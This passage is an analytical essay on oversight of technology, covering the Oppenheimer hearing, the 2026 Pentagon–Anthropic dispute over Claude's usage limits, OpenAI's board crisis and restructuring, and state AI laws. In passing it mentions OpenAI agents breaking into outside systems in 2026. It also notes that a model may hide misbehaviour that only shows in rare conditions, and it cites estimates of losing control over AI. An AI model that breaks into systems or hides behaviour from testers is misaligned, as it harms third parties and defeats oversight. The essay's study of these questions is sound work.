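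The advisers' technical doubts also proved fairly sound. Calculations in 1950 showed that the design Teller had been promoting would probably not work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better approach in early 1951, and Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition to developing the weapon. Nobody tested the diplomatic alternative, since Truman made neither the public offer that Fermi and Rabi wanted nor the secret approach that Strauss and Dean had suggested.

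### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with access to secrets. In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide during the hydrogen bomb debate, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Strauss, who now chaired the Commission, gave him the choice of resigning or facing charges, and Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

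Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist friends and relatives. The most damaging fact was that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about an approach his friend Haakon Chevalier had made on behalf of the Soviet Union. That would worry any security office, but the government had known about it for years and had cleared him in 1947. Another charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman had decided to develop it.

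The hearing in April and May 1954 re-examined the advice given in 1949. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, asking Oppenheimer whether the annex had opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program." Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands other than Oppenheimer's.

The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed by four to one on 29 June, with Smyth dissenting. The majority cited his character and associations and said it did not hold his opinions on the hydrogen bomb against him. That is hard to accept entirely, since the charges included those opinions and several of his main accusers had fought him over them. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the Commission could have let it lapse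 if its only aim had been to keep secrets from him.

The procedure was also unfair. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see some of the documents Robb used, and the FBI had listened to their conversations with him and passed reports to Strauss. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, Granholm (2022) called the decision the result of "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations".

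### Whether the military won

The armed forces gained influence over atomic energy. In October 1949 Congress strengthened the Military Liaison Committee by giving it a chairman (*An Act To amend the Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1949). The Defense Department kept the Commission out of military planning and, from 1950, helped set the pace of work on the hydrogen bomb.

But the Commission survived until 1975, and it kept custody of the bombs for several years. Truman refused to transfer them to the military in 1948. He transferred a few complete weapons in 1951, during the Korean War, and Eisenhower later transferred many more. If the Army wanted to run atomic energy itself, as the scientists feared in 1945, it did not succeed.

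Both soldiers and civilians campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. Hewlett and Duncan write of a "military-Congressional alliance", but a commissioner and a few physicists started the campaign, and McMahon did more for it than any general. Regulatory capture is also a poor description, because the winners included elected officials who really feared a Soviet attack, and the president made the final decision. The clearest losers were the scientific advisers, although their legal position did not change. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954), passed two months after the ruling on Oppenheimer, kept the General Advisory Committee. The law guaranteed that scientists could advise the Commission, but it did not entitle them to see the case against their advice or protect them from punishment for giving it.

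## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the military's own testers, 2025 to 2026

Oppenheimer lost his clearance after giving advice the government had asked for. In early 2026, the Defense Department declared one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, a risk to national security after the company refused to let the military use its model Claude for two purposes. Anthropic had not been appointed to oversee the armed forces, but its contract limited what they could do with AI while the department was shrinking the internal offices responsible for checking its weapons and operations.

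### How a contract term became a limit on the military

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Customers had to accept a usage policy. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the department's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The department's version always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

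For two years the department did not treat these restrictions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract to buy AI services.

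Anthropic defended its two refusals on different grounds. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer is well placed to judge that about its own product. On surveillance, Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main argument was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. US agencies already buy personal data from commercial brokers, for example, and a model could combine those records into a profile of almost anyone. That argument may well be right, but it is about what the law should be, and a company has no special authority to settle that.

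Hegseth answered that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Under his clause, the military would still have to obey limits set by Congress, the courts and the president, but not those set by a supplier.

The department also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the negotiations. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department would have to call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception. If they did propose that, it is easy to see why a military planner would object.

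Michael's suspicions grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record link this exchange to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and name the contractor as Palantir. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Before the department imposed any penalty, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use.

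The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic made the restrictions matter more. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* reports that Michael said in May the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", because getting a model to work in classified systems takes much more than installing it on a public cloud. Yet in February Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. The department probably had alternatives that it could not switch to quickly, which would make both statements partly true.

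### The order of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until five o'clock on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential to national security.

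Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would stop a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

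A supply chain risk designation lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive purchases without going through the usual procedure for banning a contractor. The law behind the main public fight, section 3252 of the code on the armed forces, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The label typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

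Section 3252 did not allow most of what Trump and Hegseth announced. It let the secretary exclude a company from certain sensitive systems, but gave him no power over other agencies' purchases or over a contractor's unrelated business.

The department wrote its justification after the announcement. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. Regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." An official trying to win a negotiation with a company is poorly placed to judge whether it threatens national security, and the email makes it hard to believe that Michael thought Anthropic was a saboteur.

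The penalty quickly affected Anthropic's other business. According to Lin's order, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government still kept working with Anthropic. In April, after the company announced its Mythos model, senior White House officials and Amodei discussed collaborating, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun using the model.

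### OpenAI's contract

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department. OpenAI accepted the principle that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. It published some of the contract's wording.

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract applied where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Anthropic had wanted a prohibition that did not depend on the government's rules. OpenAI maintained that the contract held the department to the rules in force when it was signed. OpenAI also kept control of its technical safeguards and ran the models in the cloud, where its staff could maintain them. After criticism, the parties added a more explicit ban on the intentional surveillance of Americans.

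In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the deal's safety provisions "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken business from Anthropic, and OpenAI's technical controls may restrain a user more than a written promise would. But a limit that depends on department policy gives little protection if the department wants to change that policy, unless OpenAI's reading of the contract is right and OpenAI is willing to enforce it despite what happened to Anthropic.

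### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, and neither court could cancel both. It challenged the section 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February before Lin in San Francisco. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets companies challenge decisions only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

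On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges did agree to hear the case quickly. Until they ruled, Anthropic could keep its contracts with civilian agencies but could not enter new defence contracts, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) explains.

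Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused section 3252. She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers and the claims against some agencies that had taken no final action.

By then the government had dropped or failed to defend much of its technical case, and was left arguing that it did not trust Anthropic. On 17 March Michael had told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black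 box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). This was correct for the designation under the 2018 act, which no court had blocked, although it looked like defiance of Lin's ruling.

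Three weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The outcome depended heavily on the wording of the 2018 act. Section 3252 covers what "an adversary" may do, while the 2018 act covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought the definition depended on what the company does. The court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition.

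Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed to the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind. Anthropic had done nothing in secret and had told the customer what it would not sell. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, so its position is unsurprising, but Henderson's reading does seem more natural. Under the majority's definition, almost any supplier that controls how its product behaves could count as a risk if the department dislikes its terms.

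### Why the judges disagreed about the motive

The two courts also disagreed about why the department had acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Hegseth's actions give this some support, because he set his deadline and named the penalty on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied both to the contract.

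Lin noted that the dispute had been in the news since January, and that the same restrictions had caused no alarm for two years. Michael's memorandum also lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk had grown. Complaints to the press are not evidence about whether a company's software is safe, so including them in a security assessment suggests that the contract was not the only motive.

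The courts also applied different legal principles. After Anthropic showed that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalty, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The D.C. Circuit instead stressed that judges owe the department deference on national security.

The majority had a good answer to the point that Anthropic could not change installed models. The department will want new versions, which Anthropic trains, and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A company could try to build its own moral views into the next version. But Lin had pointed out a month earlier that the department and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, and that nothing in the department's record explained why those tests would not be enough.

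Tests are an unreliable way to find hidden behaviour, since a model might misbehave only in rare conditions that no tester thought to try. The department could have raised this serious problem, but it applies to every supplier's models, and the department admitted that Claude was no worse than the others. That makes it a weak reason to ban one company, though it does justify testing all the models more thoroughly.

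Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports Trump's policies, makes a better argument for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a system the military depends on. This is a good reason to buy from somebody else, which Lin and Anthropic both agreed the department could do. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that not doing business with the company was the less intrusive measure that Congress requires agencies to consider first. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the department had to act quickly. Urgency might justify removing Claude from military systems quickly, but it does not explain why the department needed to call the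 company a security threat while still trying to sign a contract with it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still open in November. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with contractors' non-military work, while the 2018 act keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

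### The military's own checks

If a supplier should not restrain the military, the government's own institutions must. The Pentagon's main independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 to test whether weapons work in realistic conditions, because the services that buy them have an interest in good results. The director reports to both Congress and the secretary. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

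In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and nonessential work, and the change would save more than $300 million a year. Most of that saving must come from ending contractor support, because 48 salaries add up to far less.

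Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment also complained about duplication, and the complaint may be partly right here too. The services run most tests themselves, and the director's staff review their plans and results. The cuts therefore did not stop weapons testing, but they halved the staff whose job is to tell the secretary and Congress when a test was too easy. The office concentrates on large weapons programmes, so the cuts may have little effect on chatbots. They are likely to have a larger effect on drones and command systems that use AI.

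The Pentagon's programme to prevent civilian deaths also lost support. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defence secretary, adopted it in 2022, the year after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. It placed specialists with military commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past mistakes and train staff. In early 2025 the new leadership moved to close both the centre and the policy office behind the programme. The department could not formally abolish the centre because Congress had written it into law, but that does not guarantee that it has enough staff or that commanders listen to it. The programme matters for AI because software can propose targets much faster than a human team can, which leaves less time to check whether a building is, for example, a school.

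Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the rule that deals most directly with Anthropic's refusal on weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but the 2023 version requires senior officials to review most of them before formal development and again before the military fields them. The reviewers look at whether the weapon has passed realistic tests, whether it will behave as intended and whether operators can stop it if it does not. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as human-supervised ones that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

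A fully autonomous weapon can therefore be a "lawful use" once the right officials approve it, so the two sides could not settle their dispute just by promising to obey the law. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who approve such a weapon before development. That post is also responsible for getting new technology to the troops, and the review has no outside member.

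Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 pushed the department to adopt AI faster. Besides the "any lawful use" order, it contained a subsection that promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" about responsible AI. It directed officials to make the newest models available within 30 days of their public release, and it treated slow testing and certification as obstacles to remove. There is a case for speed, because outdated software can also get soldiers killed. But testers will find it hard to recommend a delay when they have 30 days, fewer colleagues and a secretary who wants the model in use.

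Congress had meanwhile asked for more assessment in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act required the department to form a team to oversee how it assesses AI models and to develop a common framework for those assessments. The department can meet both demands only if it puts more people and money into testing, so that the tests become faster as well as better.

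### Whether a usage policy is oversight

Anthropic's usage policy gave the company little of what an oversight body needs. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, knew little about how the military used Claude, and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, which Lin called a "purely contractual limit". It relied on the department to keep its word, and might never have found out if an officer had used Claude to watch Americans.

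Anthropic's authority was just as weak. No voter chose Amodei, and the company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. It had already loosened the terms for national security customers, and it dropped most of the remaining restrictions during the negotiations. Under financial pressure, it could drop the last two as well. People who welcomed Anthropic's refusal might object if a supplier withheld its software from a war they thought just.

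But Hegseth overstated the case when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The department was still free to buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The refusal was also useful in a way that required no power over the military. Because of it, the public learned that the government wanted to keep the option of uses that Anthropic thought unsafe, and a debate began that the department's own reviewers had not started.

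The designation threatens to deter this kind of refusal. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Contractors were already worried, and one industry source told reporters in April that they feared losing work over a company's past decisions and public stances, not because it had "done a poor job". The export controls that Commerce placed on Anthropic's newest models in June unsettled suppliers further. The government is punishing those who impose limits, and this can work even if Anthropic eventually wins, because few companies can afford years of litigation against their largest customer.

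The department argues that elected officials should decide, which implies a role for Congress, but Congress has mostly asked to be told what the department is doing. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The following year's act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These provisions help legislators notice policy changes, but they do not forbid either use that Anthropic refused.

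In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which goes further. It would restrict using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, bar the department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Such a law would address Hegseth's objection to unelected executives. It would also bind every supplier and every future secretary, which neither Anthropic's policy nor Directive 3000.09 can do.

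## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its investors, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon depended on the company's own managers, who could have dropped them under financial pressure. OpenAI's founders tried to guard against that kind of pressure by putting a nonprofit board above the business. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days agreed to take him back.

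### A board with a duty to its mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) described their solution, a company controlled by the nonprofit that could take investors' money but limited how much investors could earn. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

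The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the board, according to The Fletcher School.

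The board could also add or remove directors by majority vote. *Non-profit motives*, a press article from November 2023, described the board as "answerable only to itself". These rules kept investors from outvoting the directors, but the company still needed the investors' money.

### Five days in November 2023

By then the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were not employees and held no shares in the company.

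On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Their statement, published by OpenAI (2023), said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it hard for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people were leaving, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

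The directors had named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, but she soon moved to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023). On Sunday night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch.

On Monday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. Meanwhile, in an open letter, OpenAI employees told the directors to reinstate the two men and resign, and said they might otherwise follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

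Many of the signers also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Employees could expect to sell at that price only if the company survived.

Late on Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Of the four who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, took the third seat.

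### Why the board lost

The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone keep working for OpenAI. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so a team that moved there could have resumed much of its work. The nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI, but the company would have had few employees and an angry main investor.

According to the letter's signers, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Investors and employees had signed papers that allowed for that. But if the company had collapsed, its researchers would probably have built the same systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could restrain them. So by Monday the directors could no longer serve the mission by holding out, even if they had been right about Altman.

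Employees had reasons other than money to support Altman. Many admired him, and nobody had told them what he had done wrong. The share sale gave them a strong reason to want him back, and Microsoft's offer made it safe to threaten to leave, but nobody can say how many would have signed without either. Nadella openly backed Altman (Fortune, 2024), which is good evidence that Microsoft wanted him restored, though not that it wanted weaker safety oversight.

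The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They moved fast, gave important partners no warning, and did not let Altman answer their concerns. Toner did not give detailed examples in public until May 2024, when she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The board had no regulator or court behind it, so it needed the staff to believe it, and keeping its reasons private made that very unlikely.

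### The outside review

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This challenges the popular story that greedy investors defeated a safety-minded board. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion and that their public statement had described their reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

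According to OODA Loop (2024), OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. The two directors who oversaw the review also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests, because part-time directors know mostly what the chief executive tells them. If they cannot believe him, they cannot judge whether his products are safe. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness at a trial in 2026.

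Altman rejoined the board after the review, and the board added three directors who had held senior posts at Sony, Instacart and the Gates Foundation. It also created an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### The restructuring and the attorneys general

In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business, The Fletcher School reports. That December OpenAI proposed to separate the company from the nonprofit, which would become a charity with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics.

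This time officials outside the company could object. State attorneys general supervise charities, and in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and OpenAI agreed in May 2025. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) still argued that many of its critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

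In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan. Jennings's announcement and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contain the main conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
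- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings without being a member. Within a year a second director must also serve only the Foundation.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change in the company's control or mission. It also pays for experts the attorney general hires to review such changes.

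A San Francisco court can settle disputes under the California agreement, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement on its own.

In return, OpenAI could remove the caps on profit. The Foundation received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. It gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, but OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

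The mission also lost some of its legal force. Not For Private Gain quotes the old operating agreement, under which the mission took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". The new rule excludes profit considerations only from safety and security decisions, so its effect depends heavily on who classifies the decisions. For example, delaying a model's release from March to June for more testing could be classified as a safety decision or a commercial one.

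The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board arguably tried to do so in November 2023, when it fired Altman, but it failed. Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sit on the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

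OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". This concern has some merit, since the directors in 2023 seem to have known too little about the company and its staff. But directors who approve a product's business plan in one role will find it hard to block that product in the other.

### Subpoenas and Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, had sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. In 2025 OpenAI used that case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy group, said a sheriff's deputy had served a subpoena at his home. The subpoena demanded, among other things, documents about a California bill on AI safety.

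Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. That is a reasonable question about an organisation that has entered a lawsuit on a competitor's side, but it does not justify asking about a state bill or sending demands to groups that had stayed out of the case. A small charity has to spend money and time responding even to a subpoena that fails, which may discourage other critics.

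On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims. The jury never decided his main question, whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt by Musk, who had founded the rival company xAI, to sabotage a competitor. Musk said he would appeal.

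At the trial, Brockman revealed that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. He no longer sits on the Foundation's board, but he is still one of the executives it is meant to supervise.

### The safety committee in 2026

On paper the Safety and Security Committee is stronger than any government tester in the United States because it can stop a release, but it is hard to tell whether it uses this power. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, which severely tested the committee. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

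Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee that month. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years at 15 percent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. His appointment is some evidence that the board will accept a critic.

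David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon afterwards. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then fixing the problems that appear, which he said "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted standards closer to those of nuclear power.

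OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. It had also delayed a model's release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). The delay counts in the company's favour, but it is weak evidence about the committee unless the committee ordered it against the wishes of Altman and his managers.

### What an internal board can do

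The best defence of OpenAI's changes is that a nonprofit without capital could not have kept building the most advanced models. A board that refused investors' terms might have kept its principles but lost any influence over how those models are built. This is probably true, but the same need for capital made the board weak. Each funding round gave investors another chance to ask for changes, and the directors could refuse only by putting the company's future at risk.

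In 2025 the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI, though the company had planned to end that control. They did better than the directors had in 2023, mainly because OpenAI's staff could not overrule them by resigning. But California's memorandum mentions OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first condition keeps the headquarters in the state, so California also has a stake in the company's growth. Neither office specialises in testing AI models, and neither agreement requires OpenAI to report when the committee considers halting a release and decides against it.

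An internal board can still be useful because its members can see things that outsiders cannot and can act before a product is released. But a board that answers to nobody outside the company has no one to support its good decisions or correct its mistakes, and OpenAI's directors needed both support and correction in 2023. Christiano has asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". For his own committee, that would mean publishing its decisions on major releases and the reasons for them.

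## US state AI laws, election money and federal override, 2024 to 2026

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because state law already gave their attorneys general power over charities. Legislators in California and New York wanted public bodies created specifically to watch the developers of frontier AI models. California's legislature approved one in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's is due to begin work in January 2027, under a law weaker than the bill the legislature passed. AI investors have spent millions of dollars opposing one of that law's authors. President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have also tried to override state AI laws.

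### California's Frontier Model Division

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Later versions covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train, thresholds that few if any models had reached. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, follow it, and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would also have sent their plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

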